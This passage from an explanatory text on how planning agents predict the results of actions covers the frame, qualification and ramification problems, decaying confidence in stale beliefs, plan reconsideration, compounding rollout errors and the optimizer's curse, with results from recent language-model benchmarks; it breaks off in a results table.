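Alive(Result(a, s)) ↔ Alive(s) ∧ ¬(a = shoot ∧ Loaded(s))

Once the gun is loaded, waiting does not fire it, so it is still loaded afterwards. The person is therefore dead after the shot.

### Preconditions nobody listed

The robot can use these methods to work out what follows from its rules, but the rules may be incomplete. Its precondition for unlocking requires only that it be at the door with the key, but the card reader must also have power, the key must not have expired, and the bolt must not be jammed. Suppose the power is off. The robot predicts a 5-minute trip, but it spends 1 minute trying to unlock the door and then needs the usual 12 minutes for the short route with the door locked, so the trip takes 13 minutes.

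An action can depend on more conditions than anyone could list, which McCarthy called the qualification problem. He illustrated it with a puzzle in which missionaries and cannibals have to cross a river in a small boat. Rowing across requires oars and rowlocks that are unbroken and fit each other, and we could keep adding such conditions indefinitely. Similarly, if a robot had to prove that every condition for unlocking a door held, it could never conclude that it could unlock the door.

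The usual remedy is another default, under which an action works if its listed preconditions hold and there is no sign of anything unusual. If the robot learns of a power cut, it withdraws the conclusion that it can unlock the door. Otherwise it goes ahead. This is sensible, but the prediction will still be wrong if there is a power cut the robot doesn't know about.

### Indirect effects

An action also has indirect effects, which follow from its direct ones. When the robot drives to another room, the parcel on its tray goes too. Working out these indirect effects is called the ramification problem.

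To predict the indirect effects of driving, the robot needs a causal rule that moving the robot moves whatever is on its tray. We can't avoid listing these effects just by giving it a general constraint that if the parcel is on the tray, it is in the same room as the robot. If the robot drives from room A to room B, the constraint holds if the parcel moves with it, but also if the parcel falls off the tray and stays in room A. Each outcome involves one change besides the robot's location, so a preference for small changes doesn't help the robot choose between them. We can build the causal rule into the successor state axiom for the parcel's location.

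The robot can predict an effect only if somebody has thought to write a rule for it. Suppose that unlocking the door after six o'clock sets off an alarm, and that a guard then comes and holds the robot for 20 minutes. The robot's axiom for the alarm lists only the test button as a trigger, so the robot derives that the alarm will stay silent and predicts a trip of 5 minutes. It correctly predicts that the door will unlock, but it misses the delay because its rules leave out the indirect effects.

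### Hidden facts

Even with perfect rules, the robot may not know enough about its starting situation. Suppose it no longer has the key and hasn't seen the door today. It can work out that picking up the parcel won't affect the door, but not whether the door is locked, so it should predict that the short route will take either 4 minutes or 12.

Many planning programs avoid such answers by treating every fact missing from their description as false. If the description doesn't mention furniture in the corridor, the program treats the corridor as clear. This is convenient when the description is complete, but when it isn't, the program makes a definite prediction without the information to support it.

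*From Actions to Obligations* (Cignarale, 2026) presents a deontic logic, a logic of what agents ought to do, in which an agent simulates each available action before choosing. The agent starts with a set of possible worlds, each with a number for how desirable it is. For each action, it keeps every world that could result and averages their values. It ought to take the action with the highest average.

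In his main example, which comes from the philosophers Niko Kolodny and John MacFarlane, ten miners are trapped together in one of two shafts, and water is about to flood both. The agent doesn't know which shaft they are in, and has enough sandbags to block only one. The numbers of miners saved are:

| | Miners in shaft A | Miners in shaft B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block A | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Block B | 0 | 10 | 5 |
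| Block neither | 9 | 9 | 9 |

The agent should block neither shaft, even though blocking A would be best if the miners are in A, and blocking B would be best if they are in B. These two facts don't imply that the agent should block one of the shafts, because each recommendation relies on knowing where the miners are, and the agent won't know that when it chooses.

Another of Cignarale's examples shows how an agent can calculate correctly and still choose the worse action because it doesn't know a relevant fact. Alice can give a patient one of two drugs. The first almost always works, unless the patient has a particular allergy, in which case it never does. The second works 40% of the time either way. Alice doesn't know whether the patient has the allergy, so she expects a success rate of 50% from the first drug and chooses it. The patient does have the allergy, so the treatment fails. Her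 colleague Bethany, who knows about the allergy, can simulate what Alice would do with that information and work out that she should tell Alice.

The logic treats all possible worlds as equally likely, so a choice can depend on how the agent divides up the possibilities. If the robot considers only whether the door is locked, the short route takes (4 + 12)/2 = 8 minutes on average, so it takes the long route. Suppose it also considers whether the corridor light is on, and knows that the light is always on when the door is locked. There are then two worlds with an unlocked door and one with a locked door. The average falls to (4 + 4 + 12)/3, or about 6.7 minutes, and the robot takes the short route, though it has learned nothing about the door. Cignarale plans to add probabilities, which would solve this problem if the agent had good ones.

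He also generally assumes that agents know the results of their own actions. The logic therefore handles uncertainty about the situation, but an unlisted precondition or a missing indirect effect would still make a prediction wrong.

### Actions the robot can describe but not perform

McCarthy and Hayes wanted an intelligent machine to be able to tell whether it could figure out how to do something or had to get information from elsewhere. Robert Moore, a computer scientist who developed a logic of knowledge and action in the late 1970s and 1980s, studied this problem using the example of a safe. Anyone at the safe who dials its combination will open it. John is at the safe and knows this rule, but he can't open the safe if he doesn't know the combination.

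The difference lies in the order of two phrases:

- John knows that there is some number that is the combination.
- There is some number that John knows to be the combination.

Anyone who knows how safes work satisfies the first condition. To open the safe, John has to satisfy the second.

Suppose the robot's door has a keypad with a four-digit code. The robot can correctly derive that entering the right code will unlock the door. It can also physically enter any of the 10,000 possible codes, including the right one, but it doesn't know which keys to press. If it predicts 5 minutes because it is able to enter the right code, it has assumed that it will succeed. Trying the codes one by one, at 3 seconds each, could take more than 8 hours.

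But the robot doesn't need to know the code when it makes its plan. If it knows that the code is on a notice in the caretaker's office, it can plan to read the notice and then enter whatever it says. Moore's theory allows for this by treating what an agent will know after each action as another effect the agent has to predict.

### Language models that write the rules

Language models now help find the preconditions and effects of actions. *TESS* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that plans household tasks in VirtualHome, a simulated home. The simulator describes each scene as a list of objects, their states and the relations between them, such as a mug being on a table. GPT-4.1 wrote two Python functions for each type of action. One checks whether the action is possible, and the other updates the scene description with the action's effects. The agent then searches for a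 sequence of actions that leads to its goal.

The program deals with the frame problem by keeping the whole description and editing only what the function changes, so nobody has to state that opening the fridge leaves the mug on the table. Xu and colleagues considered asking a model to write out each new state instead, but this was impractical because the scenes contain hundreds of objects.

The qualification problem remained. When they inspected the functions, they found that most cases were correct but that several preconditions were missing:

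- An agent with both hands full can't operate other objects.
- Nobody can open a dishwasher while it is running.
- An appliance with a plug must be plugged in before anyone can switch it on.

The model's instructions stated that the agent could hold at most two objects, but the model didn't infer how having full hands would affect operating things. In cases like the unplugged appliance, the agent may already have the relevant fact in its description. More observation wouldn't help, because the function never checks that fact.

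To measure the effect of such errors, Xu and colleagues replaced parts of the system with correct versions. With correct goals but the model's functions, the agent completed 82.0% of the tasks. With the simulator's true rules as well, it completed 92.5%, so in this setting mistakes in the rules lowered the completion rate by 10.5 percentage points. The remaining failures came from the search's limit of 500 steps, and disappeared when the researchers removed it. A real home would probably be harder, since VirtualHome has a fixed set of rules and the results of its actions don't vary.

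The written rules were still useful because models that produced plans directly often left out necessary steps, such as opening a cabinet before taking something from it. An explicit precondition catches that mistake if a person or a model has included it in the rules.

### Language models that predict the result themselves

*EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models can predict the result of an action when they have all the rules. The actions are calls to software tools, such as marking a task as complete. In each of 400 samples, from 167 simulated environments, a model gets the complete starting state, the call and the tool's code, and has to predict the tool's reply and list every change to the state. The correct answers come from running the code, and a predicted state counts as right only if it matches exactly.

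They tested seven models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Accuracy depended heavily on whether the call should change anything:

| Changes the call should make | Predicted state exactly right, lowest to highest model |
|---|---|
| 0 | 99–100% |
| 1 | 36–72% |
| 2 | 8–28% |
| 3 | 24–36% |
| 4 | 6–30% |
| 5 | 0–4% |
| 6 | 0–8% |
| 7 to 12 | 4–28% |

The models were right on 10–23% of the 300 samples that involved a change, and on only 19–25% with their reasoning modes turned on. A program that always answered "nothing changes" would get every sample in the top row right, so the near-perfect results there are less impressive than they look. Accuracy recovers slightly for the largest changes because some of these are repetitive, such as blocking ten consecutive dates in a calendar.

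Many of the errors resemble the robot's, although here the missing information was in the code. Models often predicted the main effect and left out the side effects. When a call returned a piece of equipment, five of the six models that Liu and colleagues describe left out the log entry that the tool also adds. Models also applied preconditions that did not exist. In one sample, a valid call added three wildlife observations, and three models rejected it because they treated latitudes such as 38.75 as invalid. A fourth rejected the observations as duplicates made within a minute of each other, though they were more than 11 days apart.

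Some models even contradicted the starting state they were given. In one sample, the call marked a task as complete, and the state listed that task as "in progress". DeepSeek-V3.2 predicted an error because the task was "already completed", and MiniMax-M2.7 predicted that the tool wouldn't find the task. Liu and colleagues offer this as an illustration and don't report how often such contradictions occur. They suggest that the model's general expectations about task-management software overrode the facts it had been given.

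Exact matching makes the models look somewhat worse than they are, because some tools record the time of the call, which a model can't predict exactly. In one sample with five changes, Qwen3.5 identified all five but gave a time that was about 34 seconds off, so its answer counted as wrong. But such values can't explain most of the failures. For the six models that Liu and colleagues analysed for this, they appeared in only 23–28% of the failures on samples with three or more changes.

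The reply was often correct even when the state was wrong. For four of the models, this happened in 50–64% of the failures with three or more changes. An agent that sees only the reply, such as "equipment returned", could not tell that the predicted state is wrong and would base its next prediction on that state.

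## Beliefs that have gone out of date

Even if the delivery robot has complete rules about doors and keys, it can make a false prediction when a belief is out of date. For example, it may still be relying on a belief it formed at nine in the morning that the door is unlocked. How much the robot should trust such a belief depends on how old the belief is and how fast the world changes.

### When the world can change

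Suppose the robot starts comparing routes at 1:58, chooses the short one at 2:00 and reaches the door at 2:02. A guard who locks the door at any time after nine makes the prediction false, but what goes wrong depends on when he does it:

| Guard locks the door at | Interval | Door when the robot starts deliberating | Door when it chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12:00 | From observation to the start of deliberation | Locked | Locked |
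| 1:59 | During deliberation | Unlocked | Locked |
| 2:01 | From decision to execution | Unlocked | Unlocked |

The trip takes 12 minutes in every case. Checking the door at 1:57 would have prevented the mistake only if the guard had locked it at noon. If he locks it at 1:59, the robot's belief that the door is unlocked becomes false while the robot is still reasoning from it. If he locks it at 2:01, the robot's beliefs about the present are all true when it chooses, but it wrongly assumes that the door will stay unlocked for two more minutes.

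Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988) warned that the longer an agent deliberates, the more likely the world is to change in ways that undermine the agent's assumptions. Pollack points out in *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy* that options may also appear, disappear or change in value during deliberation.

### Old beliefs look like new ones

A hypothetical context does not record how old its beliefs are. Suppose the robot can feel the parcel on its tray as it reasons, and five hours ago it saw that the door was unlocked. Both beliefs enter the context as present facts. If the robot has stored its reasons for each belief, it can recover the belief's age, but it still needs a rule for how much less to trust a belief about a door after five hours.

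Most planning programs have relied on the persistence assumption, the default that a fact stays as it was unless the agent knows of something that changed it. Under this assumption, the agent is as sure of the fact after five years as after five minutes. In *Probabilistic Temporal Reasoning*, Dean and Kanazawa (1988) observed that an agent may have to go on believing something indefinitely because it can't infer with certainty that anything has made the belief false.

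They later gave the example of a commuter who leaves his newspaper on a train. He can easily predict that it will be gone the next time he takes that train, but not who will remove it or when. A program that keeps a belief until a specific event ends it would therefore predict that the newspaper will still be there.

### Confidence that decays

Dean and Kanazawa (1989), in *Persistence and Probabilistic Projection*, replaced the single default with a separate rule for each kind of fact. Each rule contains a survivor function, which gives the probability that a fact is still true some time after it became true. The simplest is exponential decay. If a fact is true now and λ is its rate of decay, the probability that it is still true after a time t is:

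P(still true after t) = e^(−λt)

In one example, a robot foreman in a factory has to decide which trucks to load before the drivers lose patience and leave. The probability that a truck is still at the dock falls by 5% every 15 minutes, so it is 0.95⁴, or about 0.81, after an hour and about 0.44 after four hours.

Now suppose the delivery robot's door locks at a rate of 0.1 per hour and, once locked, stays locked. Let p be the probability that it is still unlocked t hours after the robot saw it:

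p = e^(−0.1t)

The short route takes 4 minutes if the door is unlocked and 12 if it is locked, so its expected time is:

4p + 12(1 − p) = 12 − 8p minutes

This is less than the long route's 7 minutes only while p is above 0.625. Solving e^(−0.1t) = 0.625 gives t = 4.7 hours, so after an observation at 9:00 a.m., the short route remains the better choice until 1:42 p.m.

| Hours since the observation | Probability the door is unlocked | Expected time by the short route |
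|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 4.0 minutes |
| 1 | 0.90 | 4.8 minutes |
| 3 | 0.74 | 6.1 minutes |
| 4.7 | 0.625 | 7.0 minutes |
| 5 | 0.61 | 7.15 minutes |
| 8 | 0.45 | 8.4 minutes |

At two o'clock the robot should take the long route, even though the door is probably unlocked. The long route takes 3 minutes longer if the door is unlocked (a 61% chance) but saves 5 minutes if it is locked (a 39% chance), so it is slightly faster on average.

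A decision can also go out of date before the robot acts on it. At 1:30, the expected time by the short route is 6.9 minutes, so the robot chooses it. A queue for the lift then delays its departure until 2:00. By then the long route is better, only because the robot's observation of the door is half an hour older. To handle such cases, Dean and Kanazawa's planner records its reasons for a decision and a level of expected benefit below which it will reconsider. The robot could record its choice as "short route, if I leave before 1:42".

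These figures depend on the door staying locked once someone locks it. If it also unlocks at a rate of 0.1 per hour, the probability that it is unlocked falls towards one half instead of zero:

p = 0.5 + 0.5e^(−0.2t)

The short route is then better for 6.9 hours after the observation, because some doors that locked in the meantime will have been unlocked again.

### Where the curve comes from

Dean and Kanazawa wanted the robot to learn its survivor functions from experience. The robot records how long a fact lasts each time, and the estimated probability that the fact still holds drops by an equal amount at each recorded duration. Suppose the door stayed unlocked for 2, 3, 5 and 9 hours on four occasions. The estimated probability that it is still unlocked is 1 for the first 2 hours, 0.75 until 3 hours, 0.5 until 5, 0.25 until 9, and 0 after that. On this evidence, the robot should trust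 its observation for only 3 hours. To use this method, the robot has to keep checking facts that it would otherwise take for granted.

Their program simplified this by assuming the general shape of the curve and estimating only its parameters. For exponential decay, it set the half-life equal to the average duration, after subtracting any initial period without decay. But the half-life is only about 69% of that average. If doors stay unlocked for 10 hours on average and decay starts immediately, this method makes the agent rely on an observation for 6.8 hours instead of 4.7.

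An exponential curve can be the wrong shape for how confidence in a belief falls over time. Dean and Kanazawa noted that many facts are almost certain to persist at first, then quickly become doubtful around their average duration. Exponential decay instead falls fastest at the start. They described a planner choosing between two trucks that arrived at different times. According to the exponential curve, the truck that arrived later is more likely to be there now, and whichever truck is loaded second has about the same chance of still being there. The planner therefore loads the later arrival first, and the driver who has waited longest may leave. To reduce this problem, they added an initial period during which confidence doesn't fall, and they also worked out a version with a straight-line decline.

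If a guard locks the robot's door at noon almost every day, a smooth curve can't describe how an observation of the door goes out of date. If the robot sees at 9:00 that the door is unlocked, that observation is still reliable at 11:59 but nearly worthless at 12:01. Dean and Kanazawa suggested treating a sudden drop in the recorded durations as a sign of an event that the robot has no rule for. In their factory, such an event might be an announcement that the building will close in 15 minutes, after which several drivers leave.

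### Reasoning that takes time

At a locking rate of 0.1 per hour, the two minutes the robot spends deliberating hardly matter. There is a 39% chance that the guard locks the door between 9:00 and 1:58, and about a 0.2% chance that he locks it during those two minutes. Deliberation time matters much more when the world changes quickly or the agent has a deadline.

In a standard example, a villain has tied Nell to a railway track, and Dudley has to work out how to save her before the train comes. *Time-Situated Reasoning Within Tight Deadlines and Realistic Space and Computation Bounds* uses this example to show that planning is itself an action that takes time. Suppose the train arrives in 10 minutes and Dudley spends 4 of them finding a plan that takes 7 minutes to carry out. The plan would have worked when he started thinking, but by the time he finds it, only 6 minutes are left. Planning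 how to plan also takes time, so it doesn't avoid the problem.

Ordinary logic determines which conclusions follow from a set of premises, however long it takes to reach them, so it doesn't represent beliefs going out of date during reasoning. *Reasoning Situated in Time I* (Elgot-Drapkin and Perlis, 1990) proposed step logic, in which each round of inference takes one unit of time. The agent has a belief about what time it is, Now(t), and one step later replaces it with Now(t + 1). Step logic therefore describes how an agent's conclusions change as it reasons, and it allows the agent to withdraw earlier conclusions.

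Suppose the delivery robot begins deliberating at 1:40 and takes five minutes. If it uses an ordinary hypothetical context, it copies in "it is 1:40", calculates that its observation is 4 hours and 40 minutes old, and chooses the short route at 1:45. By then the observation is too old to favour that route. If it uses a step logic, it updates the time as it reasons, so at 1:42 it can work out that the short route is no longer better. The agent's belief about the present time is the only one certain to become outdated during deliberation, and the agent can always correct it using only a clock.

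But the robot can't learn from a clock that the guard locked the door at 1:43. It has to observe a change like that, and then decide whether the plan is worth reconsidering.

### How often to reconsider a plan

Reconsidering a plan lets an agent abandon it if it rests on old beliefs, but more beliefs can go out of date while the agent reconsiders. Bratman and colleagues proposed that an agent commit to its plans and normally ignore options that conflict with them. In the early 1990s, researchers tested how commitment affects an agent's score in Tileworld, a simulated grid where the agent earns points by filling holes with tiles while objects appear and disappear.

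Kinny and Georgeff (1991), in *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, used a simplified version of Tileworld. Their bold agents finished a plan before reconsidering it, while their cautious agents reconsidered at every opportunity. The researchers varied how fast the world changed and how long planning took, and measured effectiveness, the agent's score as a fraction of the highest possible score. In slowly changing worlds the bold agents did better, because the cautious ones wasted time re-examining plans that were still good. In fast-changing worlds the cautious agents could do better if planning took little time, because the bold ones kept heading for targets that had disappeared. A bold agent also improved if it replanned whenever its target disappeared.

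Pollack repeated the experiment in a more complex Tileworld, where agents also had to refuel and could earn extra points by matching the shapes of tiles and holes. She tested 14 degrees of commitment, from an agent that stopped to consider every change it noticed to one that seldom reconsidered its plan before finishing it. She combined each degree with 11 rates at which the world changed, and ran 51 trials of each combination. Each trial lasted 80,000 ticks, and the agent took one tick to move one unit of distance.

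The most committed agent did better on average at every rate of change, although the difference was not statistically significant at the slowest and fastest rates. Its advantage grew as the world changed faster, reached a peak, and then shrank. Pollack explained this by two effects that grow with the rate of change. A faster-changing world presents more options to think about and leaves less time for thinking, so ignoring most of them helps more. But an agent in such a world completes fewer of its tasks, so it loses more by ignoring a good opportunity.

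Unlike in Kinny and Georgeff's experiments, commitment never became a disadvantage in hers, perhaps partly because her agents could still interrupt a plan for an option that seemed important enough. Both sets of results come from a deliberately artificial world, so they are stronger evidence that the right amount of reconsideration depends on how fast the world changes than they are of what that amount should be elsewhere.

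### When the maze changes

The Tileworld agents could see when a hole disappeared, but in experiments Richard Sutton published in 1990, an agent could discover a change only by running into it. His program, Dyna, learned to find its way through a maze on a grid. After each real step, it recorded the action's result in a world model. Between real steps, it practised on remembered states and actions, using the model to predict the results. It could then learn a good path from fewer real steps, provided the model was still correct.

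In one experiment, the agent learned a short path around a barrier. After 1,000 steps, Sutton blocked that path and opened a longer one at the other end of the barrier. The agent kept trying the old path and for a while received no reward. But each time it ran into the new obstacle, it corrected its model, and eventually it found the longer path.

In the other experiment, the agent began with only the longer path. After 3,000 steps, Sutton opened a shortcut and left the longer path open. The ordinary version of Dyna never found the shortcut. Its model still showed a wall there, so further planning still led it to the longer path. It sometimes acted at random, but it would have needed many random steps in the right direction to reach the opening.

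An agent whose outdated belief makes it too optimistic about an action takes the action and discovers the mistake. If the belief makes it too pessimistic, it avoids the action and never gets the evidence that would correct the belief. The delivery robot, for example, always took the long route, so it never learned how quick the short one was.

Sutton's remedy was to add a bonus to the predicted reward of any action that the agent hadn't tried for a long time:

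predicted reward + κ√τ

Here τ is the number of time steps since the agent last tried the action in the real maze, and κ is a small constant that controls the size of the bonus. Because Dyna used this bonus in planning, it could work out a whole route to a distant place that it had not tested recently. The version with the bonus found the shortcut.

Suppose the robot subtracts a bonus of √d minutes from the predicted time of a route that it last took d days ago. Before the bonus, it predicts 12 minutes for the short route and 7 for the long one. It took the long route yesterday, so it reduces that prediction to 6 minutes. The short route's reduced prediction falls below 6 minutes after 36 days, and the robot tries it. If the door is still locked, the robot has wasted 5 minutes. If the door is now always unlocked, the robot saves 3 minutes on every trip from then on.

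The bonus doesn't make the prediction more accurate. The robot has no evidence that the short route has become quicker, and in a building where nothing changes, the extra trips only waste time. They are also a poor idea if one trial of the untested action could do serious damage.

### Language models that lose track of the current state

Language-model agents can also reason from an outdated description of the world. *SIMMER* (Lu, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) tested this on 100 cooking tasks in a simulated kitchen with 77 kinds of action and 262 objects. Six models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus 4.6, each wrote complete plans, which a program then carried out step by step.

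The program counted two kinds of failure. An immediate failure occurs when an action's precondition isn't met, such as when the agent tries to slice a lemon without holding a knife. A latent failure lets the plan continue but spoils the result. For example, a robot slices raw chicken on a clean board and later uses the same board for salad. Its belief that the board is clean was true at the start, and it gets no sign while working that this has changed.

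The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, wrote only 17 plans without any failure. Depending on the model, 66–99% of plans contained an immediate failure and 29–56% a latent one. Some immediate failures came directly from outdated beliefs, such as plans to open a fridge that was already open, pour from an empty container, or fetch an object from a place where it no longer was. More often, the plan called for something the agent physically couldn't do, such as picking up an egg while holding a bowl.

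*SIMMER* measures whether a model keeps its predicted state up to date as it plans. The models write their plans before anything happens, and every change comes from the plan's own earlier steps, so no observation goes out of date during the test. The test therefore doesn't measure whether a model can detect when an old observation is no longer reliable.

Lu and colleagues also asked the models to predict the changes caused by each action, check for problems, and revise the action if necessary. GPT-5.4 then produced 54 plans without a failure, up from 13, but every plan from Llama 3.3 70B still had one. When the researchers asked GPT-5.4 only to track the state, its immediate failures fell from 1.75 to 0.69 per plan, but its latent failures stayed at about 1.1 and fell only when the instructions included safety checks. A model can apparently track where everything is without recording that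 the board is contaminated.

Feedback after each step had a similar limit. In ReAct, the model sees the updated state before choosing its next action. With this method, GPT-5.4's immediate failures fell to 0.06 per plan, but its latent failures rose to 1.98. The feedback didn't reveal latent failures, and the extra actions the model took when it replanned created more chances to cause them.

*Why We Need World Models for AGI* (Alaswad, Alrahhal and colleagues, 2026) compared language models with agents that had direct access to the state of a game. The agents won about 79% of their games and the language models won 11%. The language models' failures included errors in tracking the state. But the agents had also trained on the game, so the gap doesn't show how much state tracking alone contributed.

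For evidence from longer runs, Song and Cai (2027), in *World Model Science*, a paper released in September 2026, used logs of agents working on puzzles, customer service, research questions and simulated household tasks. At each step, they reconstructed the state of the world that the agent's behaviour implied and compared it with the true state. They calculated an error e between 0 and 1 from the weighted differences, and then:

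Fidelity = 1 − e

Local–global gap = L − fidelity

L is 1 if the agent's current action is valid and 0 if it isn't. A large gap therefore means the agent is taking valid actions while its overall picture of the task is wrong, an error that would be missed by checking only whether each action is valid. On GAIA, a test for general assistants, the gap was largest when agents drew intermediate conclusions, at 0.857. Since L can't exceed 1, fidelity at those points was at most about 0.14.

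The measure also counts errors other than stale beliefs. Depending on the task, the reconstructed state can include the agent's progress, its plan and the rules it must follow, and an agent may have been wrong about some of these from the start. But the timing of the errors shows that they often last. In a simulated retail service, they came in longer runs than they would have if each step had the same independent chance of error. The data fit better with a model in which the chance of an error depends on whether there was one at the previous step.

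Wrong beliefs didn't persist everywhere. In ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, agents quickly dropped them, but they often dropped correct beliefs too.

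## Comparing predictions: errors that grow with steps and with options

To predict the outcome of a plan with several actions, an agent uses a world model, such as the one Sutton's Dyna built of its maze, to predict the result of each action in turn. Every prediction after the first starts from a predicted state instead of an observed one. Researchers call this chain of predictions a rollout. Small errors can become large when the agent chains predictions, and also when it compares the rollouts of different plans.

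### Long rollouts

Suppose the delivery robot plans a round of 35 deliveries. At each step its world model has a 98% chance of predicting the next state correctly, and its errors are independent. The chance that the whole rollout is correct is:

0.98³⁵ ≈ 0.49

If each delivery has an independent 2% chance of being predicted wrongly, the chance that a rollout contains no errors is 82% for 10 deliveries and 13% for 100. Real errors often come in runs, as Song and Cai found in their simulated retail service. At the same average error rate, more rollouts contain no errors than if the errors were independent, but the rollouts that go wrong contain more of them.

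The error in the robot's predicted total score may matter more than whether every detail is right. Say the robot scores one point for each parcel that arrives on time. Let ε be the chance that the model makes a mistake at a given step if it has been right until then.

1. By step t the model has had t chances to go wrong, so the chance that the predicted state differs from the real one is at most tε.
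2. If the two states differ, the prediction for that delivery can be wrong by at most 1 point. If they are the same, it is right.
3. The expected error at step t is therefore at most tε points.
4. Adding this up over a round of H deliveries gives:

ε + 2ε + … + Hε = εH(H + 1)/2

For long rounds this bound is roughly εH²/2, so doubling the number of deliveries roughly quadruples it. With ε = 0.02, the bound is 1.1 points for 10 deliveries, 4.2 for 20 and 12.6 for 35.

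This bound is a worst case. For 100 deliveries it allows an error of 101 points, although the robot can score only 100. It also assumes that the predicted and real states never match again after a mistake. Suppose the schedule has a long pause after every fifth delivery, so that a delay in one group of five never affects the next. The bound for each group is then 0.02 × 15 = 0.3 points, and for all seven groups it is 2.1 points instead of 12.6. With regular pauses, the bound grows in proportion to the number of deliveries, not its square. Some mistakes don't matter, such as a wrong prediction about whether a corridor light is on.

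The bound can also be too low if the robot underestimates ε. A model that is right 98% of the time on the robot's usual routes may do much worse on a route it has never taken.

*Agentic World Modeling* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 400 works that has not yet been peer reviewed, recommends shorter planning windows to limit compounding error. The agent splits a long task into segments it can check and replans after real feedback. The survey argues that this is more effective than making single steps look more accurate. A sharp drop in success at a particular horizon is a sign that the window is too long.

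### The option that looks best

Now suppose the robot can choose among ten routes that all actually take 10 minutes. It doesn't know this, so it estimates the time for each route. Its estimates are unbiased, meaning right on average, and their errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2 minutes. The robot picks the route with the lowest estimate. On average, that estimate will be 6.9 minutes, but the trip will take 10.

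Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The optimizer's curse* that, in general, an agent that takes its estimates at face value should expect the option it chooses to be worth less than estimated, even if every estimate is unbiased. The agent picks whichever option looks best, and an option is more likely to look best if the agent has overestimated it.

For two equally good options, we can work out the size of the effect by hand. Let the errors X and Y be independent, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The higher of the two is:

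(X + Y)/2 + |X − Y|/2

The first part averages zero. The difference X − Y is normal with standard deviation √2, so |X − Y| averages 2/√π. The expected overestimate is half of that, 1/√π, or about 0.56. With more options it grows:

| Equally good options | Expected overestimate, in standard deviations of the error |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 2.51 |

The case of three options is Smith and Winkler's own example, which the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Optimizer's curse* quotes.

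Going from 10 options to 100 adds only about one standard deviation to the overestimate, but the number of plans rises quickly with their length. With three possible actions at each step, there are 243 plans of five steps and 59,049 plans of ten. Longer rollouts also tend to have larger errors, so an agent that looks further ahead faces both more options and larger errors. Plans that share most of their steps also share most of their errors, which makes the overestimate smaller than for independent options. Even so, Chu and colleagues warn that tree search, a method that explores many branching plans, amplifies the errors of the model it uses.

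In the example of the ten routes, the chosen route takes longer than the robot predicted, but the robot loses no time by choosing it, because all ten are equally good. It does lose time if it rejects a reliable route that is faster. Suppose an eleventh route always takes 9 minutes, and the robot knows this. The robot will nearly always reject it for a route that it predicts will take about 7 minutes but that actually takes 10.

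The expected disappointment is smaller when the options' true values are further apart, because the option with the highest estimate is then often the best one. Smith and Winkler (2007) confirmed this in a correction that replaced some faulty simulation results in their paper.

### Shrinking the estimates

The robot can correct for this by combining each estimate with what it already knew about routes of that kind. Suppose the true times vary around a mean m with variance τ², and the errors in the estimates have variance σ². If both are normally distributed, the adjusted estimate is:

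m + k × (estimate − m), where k = τ²/(τ² + σ²)

The noisier the estimate, the smaller k is and the closer the result is to m. Say routes in similar buildings take 10 minutes on average, with a standard deviation of 1 minute. The robot's errors still have a standard deviation of 2 minutes, so k = 1/(1 + 4) = 0.2. A route that seems to take 6.5 minutes gets an adjusted estimate of 10 − (0.2 × 3.5) = 9.3 minutes, so the robot chooses the route that always takes 9 minutes. If the robot has the right values for m, τ and σ, the adjusted estimate is how long it should expect the trip to take, and choosing the route with the lowest adjusted estimate adds no bias.

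Shrinking can change the order of the estimates when some are noisier than others, but not when all are equally noisy. Suppose the robot estimates 6 minutes for one route, with a standard deviation of 3, and 8 minutes for another, with a standard deviation of 0.5. Shrinking moves the first estimate to 9.6 minutes and the second to 8.4, so the second route is the better choice.

The robot still needs values for m and τ. According to *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, Smith and Winkler use hierarchical Bayesian analysis, as does a later paper by the blogger. This method can estimate such quantities from the options themselves. For example, if the robot's estimates have a variance of 5 and its errors have a variance of 4, the true times have a variance of about 1. This calculation is unreliable with only three or four routes.

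Shrinking also makes exceptionally good options look worse than they are. A route that truly takes 6.5 minutes gets the same adjusted estimate of 9.3 minutes, so the robot won't try it. Averaging four independent estimates would reduce this problem by cutting the error variance from 4 to 1, which would raise k to 0.5.

A harder problem is that the robot may not know how large its errors are. If its model lacks a precondition, the robot may underestimate a route's time by the same amount every time. The estimates are then close together, so σ looks small and the robot shrinks them too little.

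### Other people's choices

Shared surroundings add a source of error that even a perfect model of the building can't remove. Suppose a second robot takes the short route 40% of the time. If the two meet in the corridor, the trip takes 15 minutes instead of 4. If the first robot considers only the other's most likely choice, it predicts an empty corridor and a trip of 4 minutes. If it considers both choices, it gets:

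(0.6 × 4) + (0.4 × 15) = 8.4 minutes

The long route takes 7 minutes, so it is better on average. The calculation gets harder if the second robot is also trying to predict the first.

Ni, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds*, tested how well language models make predictions in such settings. An event world, as they define it, has at least two actors, can change while the agent does nothing, and is known to the agent only through a log of events. They used two:

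- **Diplomacy** is a board game in which seven players move armies and fleets around a map of Europe to capture supply centres. All players write their orders in secret, and the game carries them out together. Given everyone's orders, the rules fully determine the next board.
- **Polymarket** is a market where people bet on future events. The logs show completed trades but not the offers still waiting in the market, so the next price remains uncertain even to someone who knows every trader's orders.

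The researchers built 940,000 examples from recorded Diplomacy games and 1.02 million from Polymarket. They gave each model one of two tasks. In the first, the model knows the actions of every actor and has to predict what happens next. In the second, it knows only the agent's own actions, as a real agent would when choosing. The two are related by:

P(next | log, own actions) = Σ P(others' actions | log, own actions) × P(next | log, everyone's actions)

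The sum runs over everything the other actors might do. The first factor describes how they behave, and the second describes how the world works.

Ni and colleagues fine-tuned two small open models, Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B, on 20,000 examples from each world. They also prompted GPT-6-Luna and GPT-6-Sol without further training and gave them little time to reason. For Diplomacy, they counted a prediction as correct only if it matched the entire board. For Polymarket, the model had to predict whether the price would rise, fall or stay the same over the next hour.

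| | Diplomacy, all orders known | Diplomacy, own orders only | Polymarket, all orders known | Polymarket, own orders only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned | 65.1% | 20.8% | 65.5% | 60.2% |
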